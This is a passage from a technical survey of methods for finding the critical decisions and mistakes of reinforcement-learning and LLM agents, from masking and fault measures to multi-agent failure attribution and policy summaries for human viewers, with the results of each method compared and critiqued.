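In *RICE*, the mask should randomise a step if the expected loss from doing so is smaller than the bonus. If the random action is equally likely to be left, straight or right, the original robot's expected losses are its gaps between the best action and a uniform average, which are 0 at A, 1/3 at B and 2/3 at C and D. A fully trained mask with a bonus of 0.5 would therefore randomise A and B and leave C and D alone. *RICE* describes the mask as approximating the difference between the value of the agent's action and the average value of all actions. The approach closely resembles the lazy gap, but it rewards giving up control instead of penalising taking it, and it keeps the policy under study fixed.

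A perfectly trained mask would therefore give a yes-or-no answer for almost every state. It would give C and D the same rating, and likewise A and B. The graded probabilities that people use to rank steps must come largely from incomplete training and from the network's tendency to treat similar states alike. They may still put steps in roughly the right order, because training pushes the network harder to leave a step alone if randomising it greatly reduces the return. But a probability of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular loss of return. Training several masks with different bonuses, and noting the bonus at which each step is first randomised, would give a more meaningful ranking.

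The bonus can also distort the results by rewarding long runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 at every step adds up to at most 1, which equals the reward for winning in many games. Training might then favour a mask that prolongs the game. However, Cheng and colleagues found little difference between bonuses of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

The assumption about random actions is a bigger concern, because it fails wherever an agent's own choice is worse than a random one. The faulty robot would do better by acting at random at D, so a mask trained to maximise the return would learn to randomise D. It would therefore rate D as unimportant even though D causes every failure, and this would happen even if no other decision cancelled out D's effect.

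*StateMask* had already tested this kind of training on weak agents and rejected it. In Breakthrough, its relative error was 28.57%, against 12.89% for the original method, and it was also higher in Pong, Connect 4 and Kick-And-Defend. The masked agents did better than the unmasked ones because the masks replaced some of their mistakes with random actions. The simplification therefore seems reasonable for a strong agent but risky for a weak one, which is a concern for *RICE* because it is meant to improve agents that are not yet good enough.

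### Masks for teams of agents

*StateMask* explains one agent at a time and treats the others as part of the environment. This can fail badly in a team. If any one of twenty soldiers can act at random without affecting the battle, twenty separate masks may rate every soldier as unimportant, even though the team would lose if they all acted at random.

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains the masks for a whole team together. At every step, each agent's mask chooses whether to randomise that agent's action, and the masks receive a bonus for each agent randomised. During training, a central network estimates the value of all these choices combined, so the masks can learn which agents the team can spare at the same time. After training, each mask needs only its own agent's observations.

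To test the method, Chen and colleagues randomised the action of the highest-ranked agent at each step and divided the change in reward by the change from randomising an agent chosen by chance, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. In a StarCraft battle between 27 units and 30 enemies, separate masks scored 0.74 and jointly trained masks scored 1.60. The joint masks also did better in the other six tasks, scoring 1.22 to 4.34 against 1.10 to 2.86 for separate masks. Chen and colleagues explain that *StateMask* compares the steps of one agent and was not designed to compare agents with each other. Redundancy among the 27 units may be another reason.

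The results can also make sense to a viewer. In a football game, the joint masks first picked out the player carrying the ball, then the one running to receive it, and finally the one who scored. In the StarCraft battle, they picked out units on the flanks, which were spreading out to surround the enemy.

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) trains the agents and their masks at the same time and has the agents share which states they have randomised, so that each agent avoids exploring the same states again. Each mask gives a state a score between 0 and 1, and the agent acts at random if the score is 0.5 or lower. High scores therefore mean high importance, the reverse of *StateMask*. Because the policy is still changing during training, the method is more a way to train a new agent with explanations built in than a way to explain an existing one.

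The description of the method leaves some doubt about what the scores mean. The main training loss for the mask is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[m_t] - 0.5\big)^2$$

This only pushes the average score towards 0.5. A mask that gave high scores to a random half of the states and low scores to the rest would do just as well. The algorithm adds a term for preserving the reward, and that term alone would have to identify the important states. The algorithm also labels the shared states as critical, although their scores are 0.5 or lower, which the method otherwise treats as unimportant.

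Maliha and Hougen randomised the steps that each method rated as critical and found that rewards fell by 15% to 16% for their method and by 10% to 15% for the others. They say that a larger fall means a better explanation, but then describe their own result as the smallest fall. For every competing method, the measure of how far the policy shifted under masking is also identical across four very different games, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Sharing masks between agents may still be worthwhile, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

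### What each method needs

None of these methods needs the value network of the agent under study, whereas most measures based on gaps between action values do. These methods differ greatly in what else they need.

| Method | Recorded data | Access to the policy | Environment or simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE, Guo and colleagues | States, actions, rewards | None | Not needed |
| AIRS, Yu and colleagues | States, final rewards | None | Not needed |
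| Deep State Identifier, Liu and colleagues | Video frames, returns | None | Not needed |
| *StateMask* | None | Ask for its actions | Needed |
| *RICE* (mask only) | None | Ask for its actions | Needed |
| Team masks, Chen and colleagues | None | Ask for every agent's actions | Needed |
| *MAGIC-MASK* | None | Trains the policy itself | Needed |

An investigator who has only logs from a system that no longer runs has to use a return predictor. This may require a lot of data, since the Deep State Identifier learned Pong from 21,500 recorded episodes of 200 frames each. A mask is generally better for anyone who can run the agent in a simulator, because it tests what happens when the agent acts differently. The mask's random actions are too dangerous to try on a real car or power plant, so the accuracy of its scores for those systems depends on how realistic the simulator is.

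The amount of training a mask needs also varies widely. *StateMask* used 800 training steps for CartPole but 80 million for StarCraft II. Once trained, the network can score every state of a new run without further simulation, so it is worth training for someone who wants to examine thousands of runs by the same agent. But the mask applies only to the policy it was trained on. To check a few suspicious states, it is usually easier to replace the action in each one and run the agent to the end several times.

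## Finding the decisions behind a failure

Most of the methods so far look for decisions that strongly affect the outcome. Finding these decisions is not enough to explain a failure, because the agent may have chosen the best action even at the most important one. A decision is to blame only if another available action would have led to a better outcome.

### Important decisions and mistakes

The size of a fault is the difference between the best action value in a state and the value of the action that the policy takes there:

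$$F(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi(s))$$

The value gap starts from the same best action but subtracts the worst one, so it ignores which action the policy chose.

Suppose the robot with four decisions now goes right at the blocked door, D, instead of left. It fails in one run out of ten, and the measures give these scores:

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
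| Causal effect, random action | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.033 |
| Causal effect, previous action repeated | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fault | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value gap marks D as critical but not as a mistake. The causal effect against a random action is negative, as it was for the copy that went straight at D. But if the replacement action repeats the previous one, the effect is 0 and D looks as harmless as A, because the robot has just gone right at C and so goes right at D either way.

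A decision with a negative score is a mistake, but a mistake can also score zero or more. If going right at D opened the door half the time, it would be worth exactly as much as a random action there and so score zero, even though going left would still be better.

The size of a fault also depends on what the policy does later. Suppose that going straight at C led into a back corridor that reaches the goal 95% of the time. Going right at C is worth only 0.9 to the faulty robot, so C would have a fault of 0.05. If a developer then corrected D, going right at C would be worth 1, and the fault at C would disappear. To avoid this, one can use $V^*$ and $Q^*$, the values under the best possible policy, which put the whole fault at D. By a standard result, the faults in a run without discounting then add up, on average, to the agent's total shortfall:

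$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(V^*(S_t) - Q^*(S_t, A_t)\big)\Big]$$

For the robot, both sides are 0.1, because in a tenth of its runs it makes a mistake that lowers its return by 1. Anyone who knew $Q^*$ exactly would already have a perfect policy, so investigators have to work with estimates.

Some failures involve no fault. If no action could get a robot past the door at D, the original robot would fail just as often without making a mistake.

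### Searching a model for unsafe decisions

With a complete model of the environment, one can compute whether a better action existed. Pranger and colleagues do this for safety with importance-driven testing, which ranks states by the gap between their safest and least safe actions. The method requires the model, a deterministic policy, and a safety requirement. The safety requirement consists of a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent never enters the lava", and the lowest acceptable probability that the statement holds.

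The method keeps querying the policy until the optimistic and pessimistic estimates nearly agree everywhere. It counts a state as unsafe if even the optimistic estimate is too low.

This search tends to work backwards from a hazard. For example, an agent two steps from lava can usually still turn round, so its action there initially seems unimportant. But if the policy turns out to walk into the lava from the next tile, stepping onto that tile becomes fatal, and the earlier state moves up the ranking. Pranger and colleagues suggest that developers use this in debugging, because the unsafe region grows until it covers every state from which the policy behaves unsafely.

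That region can include states where the policy acts correctly. Suppose the faulty robot must reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.95. Its chance is 0 from D and 0.9 from the other three states, so all four are unsafe, although the robot makes a mistake only in D. To find that mistake, one would have to record which of the policy's answers lowered the optimistic estimate, which in this case is only the answer at D.

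In the grid world with lava, Pranger and colleagues required the agent to avoid the lava with certainty. They tested one policy trained from a fixed starting place and another trained from random ones. After five rounds, the method had found 51 unsafe states out of 196 for the fixed-start policy. It needed only one round to prove that the random-start policy was safe wherever safety was possible. Runs from the usual starting place could easily have missed this difference.

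The drone experiment separates faults from unavoidable failures more clearly. The drone had to avoid buildings and stay inside the area with a probability of at least 95%, and Pranger and colleagues tested a policy for each of five wind levels. At the three lowest levels, the policies were safe from every state where safety was possible. At the two highest, they were unsafe in 15 and 775 states where a safe choice existed. Random testing with a budget of 50,000 queries found 613 and 1,120 failed tests for these two policies. Most of the 613 failures were probably due to starting positions with no safe choice or bad luck with the wind, since that policy was at fault in only 15 states.

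The same method can test performance if the expected reward replaces the probability of safety. Pranger and colleagues tried this on a 426-state map of part of Barcelona, where an agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The method found several crossings where a wrong decision made the agent arrive too late. Random testing with 2,000 queries found about 13 states from which the agent failed.

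The guarantee holds only for the model, so if the robot's model left out blocked doors, the method would certify the faulty robot as perfectly safe. The model also has to list every state and the probability of every transition, which is rarely possible for a robot that sees through a camera. Each round recalculates the estimates for the whole model, and the ranking doesn't always save much time. The large saving in the drone test came with the least wind, and the ranking only cut the time from 4,016 seconds to 2,422 with the most wind.

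When the method tests only a sample from each group of similar states, as in the skiing game, it marks the whole group as unsafe if a single test fails. With large groups, it therefore marked more safe states as unsafe, which led to extra tests around them.

### Repairing the agent

If a method has found a mistake, changing what the agent does at that point should improve its results. Guo and colleagues tested EDGE this way. They collected games an agent had lost and replayed each one ten times, with random actions at the top five consecutive critical steps. If a replay led to a win, they stored its states and actions in a look-up table. In later games, the agent took the stored action whenever it reached a state nearly identical to a stored one.

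Instead of using a table, *StateMask* restarted recorded games at the start of the most critical stretch and continued training the agent from there. The results table gives the gains in win rate, in percentage points. The agents were not all the same, so the columns don't show which repair works better.

| Game | Look-up table, Guo and colleagues | Retraining, *StateMask* |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | +2.75 | +1.87 |
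| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +2.91 | +2.42 |
| Kick-And-Defend | +1.21 | +1.37 |
| Connect 4 | not tested | +2.40 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | not tested | +2.47 |
| DouDizhu | not tested | +0.47 |

The look-up table doesn't seem reliable. When Guo and colleagues used four other explanation methods to choose the steps, the repair lowered the Pong agent's win rate for three of them, by up to 3.66 points. They explain that the table sometimes replaced actions that had been fine. *StateMask* later repeated the procedure in Kick-And-Defend and You-Shall-Not-Pass. Neither agent improved when EDGE chose the steps, and the largest gain from any method was 0.75 points.

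The gains were small partly because some agents had little room to improve. The Pong agent in *StateMask* scored 0.906 on average. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, it was already winning 95% of its games, and a gain of 1.87 percentage points removed about 40% of its losses. The agents for CartPole, Breakthrough and StarCraft II were nearly optimal, so *StateMask* didn't try to repair them.

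The more fundamental reason is that most critical steps are not mistakes. Forcing the Pong agent to act at random at the 10% of steps that *StateMask* ranked as most critical lowered its win rate by 85 percentage points. The agent was clearly doing something right at those steps, so retraining could add little there. *RICE* notes that an agent may already have learned the best action in a critical state, and suggests filtering out such states in future.

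The mask can even direct retraining away from the mistake. The mask in *RICE* would rate the faulty robot's decision at D as unimportant, so retraining would probably start at C instead, and the robot would still meet the blocked door in only one run out of ten.

A better action can also be hard to find by chance. Ten random tries at D would include left at least once 98% of the time. But if the agent had to choose correctly five times in a row, with three actions at each step, there would be 243 possible sequences. If only one of them worked, ten random tries would find it about 4% of the time.

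*RICE* changes the retraining by starting some runs from critical states and the rest from the usual starting points, and by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The table compares it with ordinary further training, with the retraining from *StateMask*, and with a version of *RICE* that replaces the critical states with random states from the agent's runs. The numbers are rewards, except for malware, where they are the rate at which the agent evaded the detector. Higher is always better.

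| Task | Before | Further training | *StateMask* retraining | *RICE*, random states | *RICE*, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
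| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Malware | 42.20 | 49.33 | 50.13 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

The random-states column is the most useful comparison because it shows how much of the gain came from knowing which states were critical. In the first four tasks, which use simulated robots, random states gave 86% to 94% of the full gain, so the explanation contributed little. In mining, driving and malware, they gave only 21% to 42%, and in network defence they made the agent worse, so the choice of states clearly mattered in these tasks. The retraining from *StateMask* also made the driving and network defence agents worse. *RICE* attributes this to overfitting, since the agent practised only from critical states.

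Even a large gain doesn't prove that the chosen step was a mistake. Retraining changes the whole network, so the agent may have improved at other steps. Replacing a single action and leaving the rest of the policy unchanged would give clearer evidence.

### Naming the first decisive error

Language model agents also fail after long sequences of steps. When several agents share a task, developers want to know which one made the decisive error, and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

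They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The answer is the earliest decisive error:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z(\tau) = 1,\; Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

The definition leaves the steps before $t$ unchanged but adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes harmless slips decisive. Suppose an agent mistypes a search at step 3, repeats it correctly at step 4 and misreads a table at step 20. Correcting step 3 and every later mistake would lead to success, so step 3 would count as the earliest decisive error. Zhang and colleagues can't have intended this, since they write that not all mistakes in a run lead to failure. Letting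 the agents choose their own steps after the correction would avoid the problem, but the result could then vary between continuations.

Three experts read the logs and judged which error was decisive. This took them 84 hours in total. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they discussed those until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having a language model find the error. The model could read the whole log at once, check one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decide which half of the remaining log contained the error. With the best method for each task, accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. The agent is easier to identify because one agent may act many times in a run, and choosing any of its steps gives the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based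 Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) links each step to the later steps that use its content. A language model marks suspicious steps, follows the links to see where each error came from and what it affected, and then chooses the decisive step. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another overlooked one of the films when comparing two rankings at step 16, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. *DeFA* correctly chose step 16.

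Deng and colleagues also tested their method on part of Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators produced its 12,326 failed runs by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The label therefore comes from an experiment instead of an annotator's judgement. The table gives each method's percentage of correct answers when all of them used the language model GLM-5.2. ErrorProbe, one of the stronger competing methods, works backwards from visible symptoms and tests several explanations.

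| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within 3 steps | Pro, exact step | Pro, within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9 | 68.5 | 69.7 | 89.3 |
| Repeated halving | 31.5 | 60.9 | 64.3 | 91.7 |
| ErrorProbe | 43.5 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 92.3 |
| *DeFA* | 52.7 | 71.7 | 80.3 | 95.3 |

On Who&When, *DeFA* finds the exact step about three times as often as a model that reads the whole log. When any answer within three steps counts as correct, *DeFA* leads by only about three points, and with another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the simpler method led by four. *DeFA* therefore mainly helps to choose the right step within a short stretch of the log, which may not matter much to a developer who will read that stretch anyway.

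Who&When Pro is much easier, even for the simplest method. A planted error is often the only serious one in its run, and it may stand out from the text around it. An ordinary failure can contain several errors that the annotators had to choose between. A score of 80% on planted errors therefore does not guarantee similar accuracy on ordinary failures.

Some methods estimate the quality of each step instead of asking a model to read for errors. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) assigns a reward to every step and picks the lowest-reward step as the decisive error. This is close to looking for the largest fault if the rewards reflect how much worse each action was than the alternatives.

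Deng and colleagues also checked whether their diagnoses were useful for repair by giving them to a system that writes advice for an agent based on its past runs. The agent's accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual method. These gains are larger than those in the games, perhaps because written advice can also help in situations that don't closely resemble the original failure.

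### Running the agent again from the middle

None of the methods in that table tests whether correcting the chosen step would actually have rescued the run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted an agent from many points in its failed runs and counted how often it succeeded. If $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, the chance of success and the loss at that step are

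$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t], \qquad \Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

The decisive step is the one with the largest loss. The agent had to fix bugs in real software, and Shen and colleagues used only tasks it solved in two to six of eight attempts. They studied 47 failed runs in detail, with an average of 331 restarts each.

Shen and colleagues also had four language models mark the first mistake in each run. Together, the models marked 162 steps, only seven of which were the decisive step. Of the 95 distinct labelled steps that the researchers tested directly, 64 showed no loss and only four showed a loss of 0.2 or more. Two of the models also marked a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs. A human annotator almost never did that, but five of the ten human-labelled steps tested also showed no loss.

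The tests were fairly noisy. They used at least 16 restarts before and after each step, and with 16, a real fall from 0.4 to 0.3 would appear as no loss more than a quarter of the time. Still, noise can't easily explain why only four of the 95 steps showed losses of 0.2 or more.

A more serious objection is that this method measures the agent against its own usual behaviour. The faulty robot's chance of success is 0.9 until it goes right at C and finds the door blocked, then falls to 0. It always goes right at D, so its chance does not change there. The method would place the entire loss at C, where the robot did the only sensible thing, and none at D, where it made the real mistake. Similarly, if a coding agent nearly always misreads a certain file, its chance of success will barely change when it does so again, so the method could miss the mistake.

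The agent's own chance of success, however, is the right measure for deciding when to abandon a run. In a calculation from recorded runs, restarting the task at the best point raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a language model had labelled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

Detecting a mistake that the agent always makes requires supplying a better action. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reviews methods that do this. CausalFlow replaces a step and re-executes the rest of the run where possible. REFLECT inserts a corrective message and lets the agent continue. A helpful message might rescue a run even if it comes long after the mistake, so REFLECT also tries uninformative messages and corrections at the wrong step.

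Correcting the transcript isn't always enough. If an agent deleted a file at step 5, removing that step from its history won't bring the file back. In one comparison that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one with correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier code.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also warn that a restored run may not match the original. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final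 result, so it's unclear how often this problem would lead to the wrong diagnosis, but it is easy to check for by comparing an unchanged replay with the original run. Shen and colleagues compared every replayed step with the recorded one and had to discard about a quarter of the runs.

### When several mistakes share the blame

Two mistakes can combine in ways that make "the decisive error" ambiguous. Consider again the robot that passes two cupboards, X and Y, with a key in each. Suppose it skips both keys and then fails at the locked door. The blame for each omission depends on whether the door needs one key or two, and on the rule for assigning blame:

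| Rule | Either key is enough | Both keys are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error, later mistakes also corrected | X | X |
| Earliest decisive error, later actions unchanged | X | None |
| Share of the loss in chance of success | X 1/3, Y 2/3 | X 1, Y 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |

The row for loss in chance of success uses Shen and colleagues' measure, divided by the robot's initial chance of success so that the shares add up to 1. It assumes that the robot normally takes each key half the time. If either key is enough, the robot's chance of success is 3/4 at the start, 1/2 after it skips X and 0 after it also skips Y. If it needs both keys, skipping X already makes success impossible, so skipping Y gets no blame.

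The degree of responsibility comes from the theory of actual causation, which studies what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause such events. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines it as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing this one would change the outcome. If one side wins a vote by 11 to 0, each voter has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that vote became decisive. Likewise, if the robot needs both keys, each failure to take a key has a responsibility of 1/2. If either key is enough, each failure has a responsibility of 1, because taking that key alone would have been sufficient.

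These degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they can't be used to divide a fixed amount of blame. But unlike shares of blame, they show whether correcting one decision would have prevented the failure. A responsibility of 1 means it would have, while 1/2 means the developer has to correct another decision too. In that case, a developer who tests one repair at a time would see no improvement and might wrongly rule out both decisions.

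Who&When avoids these questions by always choosing the earliest decisive error. This traces every failure to a single error, but it biases the choice towards agents that act earlier. If one agent makes an arithmetic error and a second agent, whose job is to check the result, approves it, the benchmark would attribute the failure only to the first. Improving the checker might be more useful, since a better checker could also catch other errors.

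Newer benchmarks allow more than one answer. *POIROT* (2026) introduces one that requires a verdict on every agent in a team and counts a response as correct only if every verdict is right. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the failure-inducing steps that different annotators identified, along with their reasons and the actions they would have preferred. This preserves the kind of disagreement that the discussions for Who&When were meant to settle.

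A benchmark should also allow the answer that no agent was to blame, because a method that must always blame an agent will be wrong in those cases. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs of agents that use external tools and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

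## Choosing which decisions to show a person

The five highest-ranked decisions can make a poor summary, because a ranking scores each decision separately and similar states get similar scores. If Pac-Man's most important moments all involve a ghost closing in, the top five may show the same situation five times. A single state also means little without context. Amir and Amir point out that watching a self-driving car for one second reveals hardly anything useful. Showing context takes up limited viewing time, so each repetitive clip replaces one that could have shown something new.

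### Picking clips with HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir therefore build a summary from $k$ clips, each showing $l$ consecutive states with the agent's actions. Their HIGHLIGHTS algorithm selects the clips while the agent plays and uses the value gap to measure importance. In their experiments, it made five clips of 40 states each from 50 simulated games. At every step, it works as follows:

1. It adds the current state and action to a running record of the last 40.
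2. It calculates the value gap of the current state from the agent's own action values.
3. It selects the state if the summary has fewer than five clips or if the state's gap is larger than the smallest one in the summary. If the summary is already full, it drops the clip with the smallest gap.
4. Ten steps after selecting a state, it saves the running record as a clip. The clip therefore shows 29 states before the important one and ten after it.
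5. After selecting a state, it ignores the next 49, so that clips don't overlap.

Selecting clips during play takes less time and memory than storing every game and choosing afterwards, but it can miss the best moment. Suppose the smallest gap in the summary is 50, and a ghost's approach raises the current state's gap from 51 to 100 over 20 steps. The algorithm selects the state with a gap of 51 and ends the clip ten steps later, before the peak. This happens less often as the summary fills up with high-scoring states. Amir and Amir note that the algorithm is easy to adapt to recorded games, where it could look for the peaks directly.

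The printed algorithm also never clears its running record between games. If Pac-Man dies within ten steps after an important state, the clip ends with the opening of the next game. An implementation can avoid this by saving unfinished clips when a game ends and then emptying the record.

These steps don't prevent repetition across games. For the robot with four decisions, the gap between a state's best action and a uniform average gives a score of 0 at A, 1/3 at B and 2/3 at C and D. Suppose the summary has room for two one-state clips, with no waiting time between them. If the robot doesn't meet the blocked door in its first run, the summary contains B and C after that run. In the second run, another clip of C replaces B because it scores higher, so the summary shows C twice. D can never get in after that, because its score only equals the lowest one in the summary. This happens nine times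 out of ten.

The diverse version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes the third step. It finds the state in the summary that is most similar to the current one, and replaces that state's clip only if the current state has a larger gap. A second visit to C is then compared only with the first, so B stays in the summary. When the robot reaches the blocked door, D, the result depends on the similarity measure. If D counts as closer to B, it replaces B, and the summary shows the two most important decisions. If D counts as closer to C, it is left out because its score only ties with C's. The rule can also keep an unimportant state in the summary because no important state resembles it.

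### What viewers learned from the clips

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first study, 40 people recruited online watched summaries of two agents side by side and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice, and the clips did not show the score. Each person compared every pair of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, the first five clips of play, and five random clips. A second study with 48 people replaced the summary made of the first five clips with the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS.

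| Comparison | Study | Odds ratio for a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | First | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | First | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | Second | 3.06 |
| Diverse version against random clips | Second | 5.15 |
| Diverse version against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | Second | 4.2 |

An odds ratio divides the odds of choosing correctly with one kind of summary by the odds with another. For example, if people chose correctly half the time with random clips, a ratio of 2.38 would mean about 70% correct with HIGHLIGHTS, and a ratio of 5.15 would mean about 84% with its diverse version.

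The ratio of 12.09 is so high partly because the first clips were misleading. When people compared the strongest agent with the weakest, many described the strongest as taking risks, and Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game. Random clips are a fairer comparison, and in the first study HIGHLIGHTS beat them significantly only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game one. Amir and Amir explain that the two weakest agents are hard to tell apart with any summary, while the strongest and the weakest are easy to tell apart even with random clips. When they combined the data from both studies, HIGHLIGHTS' advantage over random clips was significant for all three pairs.

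Diversity helped people distinguish between the two weakest agents but made no significant difference for the other pairs. People often explained their choice by pointing to a clip in which ghosts caught the 200-game agent, or one in which the 400-game agent ate ghosts. They chose correctly, but a single clip doesn't show how often an event happens. If the algorithm had selected a rare failure of the better agent, the same reasoning would have led them to the wrong choice.

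People's confidence did not match their accuracy. In the first study, people comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, although they chose more accurately. In the second study, confidence did not differ between HIGHLIGHTS and random clips for any pair, even though accuracy did. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out. Viewers' confidence is therefore a poor way to judge a summary.

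### Helping a viewer predict the agent

People can often pick the better of two agents without being able to predict what either will do. A rival approach treats prediction as the goal and selects the examples from which a viewer could best reconstruct the whole policy. This is a form of machine teaching, the problem of finding the training examples that will lead a given learner to a given result. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem as

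$$\max_{T}\; \rho\big(\hat\pi(T, M),\, \pi\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |T| = k$$

where $T$ is the summary, $M$ is a model of how the viewer generalises, $\hat\pi(T,M)$ is the policy that such a viewer would infer from the summary, and $\rho$ measures how similar it is to the agent's real policy $\pi$. The best summary therefore depends on $M$, and Lage and colleagues compare two candidates.

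The first is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the viewer works out what the agent wants and then predicts how it would pursue that goal elsewhere. The model describes each state by a list of features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights $w$. Let $\mu^{(s,a)}$ be the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Multiplying this by $w$ gives the action value. If the viewer sees the agent choose $a$ and assumes that it chose well, the weights must satisfy

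$$w \cdot \big(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,a')}\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a'$$

Each clip rules out some possible goals. The selection algorithm searches for the smallest set of clips that rules out as many goals as the entire policy would. Lage and colleagues stop it when the summary reaches its size limit, and they fill any leftover space with random clips.

The second candidate is imitation learning, in which the viewer does not consider the agent's goal and expects it to do whatever it did in the most similar example. The model links states by similarity and spreads the known actions through these links. The algorithm then adds examples one at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions for the remaining states.

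The two models lead to different summaries of the robot. Someone who knows the map and sees the robot go right at C can infer that it prefers reaching the goal to ending the run early. The examples at B and D support the same inference, so any one of the three is enough to predict that the robot will avoid every dead end. An imitating viewer would need to see all three because the robot goes straight at B, right at C and left at D. Under either model, there is no need to show A if the viewer only has to avoid serious errors in prediction.

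However, reward inference assumes that the agent pursues its goal competently. Someone who sees the faulty robot go right at C would predict that it goes left at the blocked door, but it goes straight. The method is therefore poorly suited to a viewer who wants to know where an agent makes mistakes.

Lage and colleagues first simulated both kinds of viewer in three tasks: a grid of coloured tiles, a small Pac-Man game and a simulator for HIV treatment with two drugs. Simulated viewers generally predicted the policy much better from summaries designed for their own way of reasoning. The exception was the reward-inferring viewer in Pac-Man, which did about as well with either summary.

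They then asked 147 people to predict nine of the agent's actions in either the grid or the HIV task. Each person saw one summary, built for one of the two models. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Random guessing would score 25% in the HIV task and 20% in the grid.

| Task | Summary built for | Simulated imitator | Simulated reward-inferrer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitation | 67 | 33 | 45 |
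| HIV treatment | Reward inference | 33 | 78 | 33 |
| Grid | Imitation | 78 | 22 | 38 |
| Grid | Reward inference | 11 | 100 | 37 |

In the HIV task, 78% of people described reasoning by imitation, such as looking for the most similar blood test, and only one person described inferring a goal. The summary built for imitation worked better, but its match with how people reasoned may be only part of the reason. It showed 12 separate states, while the other summary showed sequences of three, which offered less variety if blood levels change little from one step to the next.

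In the grid, the choice of summary made no difference, even for people who reasoned about goals. But those people got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for people who described imitation. People chose their own way of reasoning, so those who reasoned about goals may have been more attentive. Still, the gap suggests that explaining how to interpret the examples might help more than choosing better ones.

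Lage and colleagues chose summaries and test questions for which the simulated viewers showed the expected pattern, so the study gave matching a good chance to make a difference. People still did worse than well-matched simulations in both tasks. Some relied on irrelevant features, such as a tile's position on the screen, even though the instructions explained that the agent responded only to colour. A realistic viewer model would have to include such misunderstandings. The evidence so far supports checking how people reason about a task before designing a summary for it, but not assuming that they all reason the same way.

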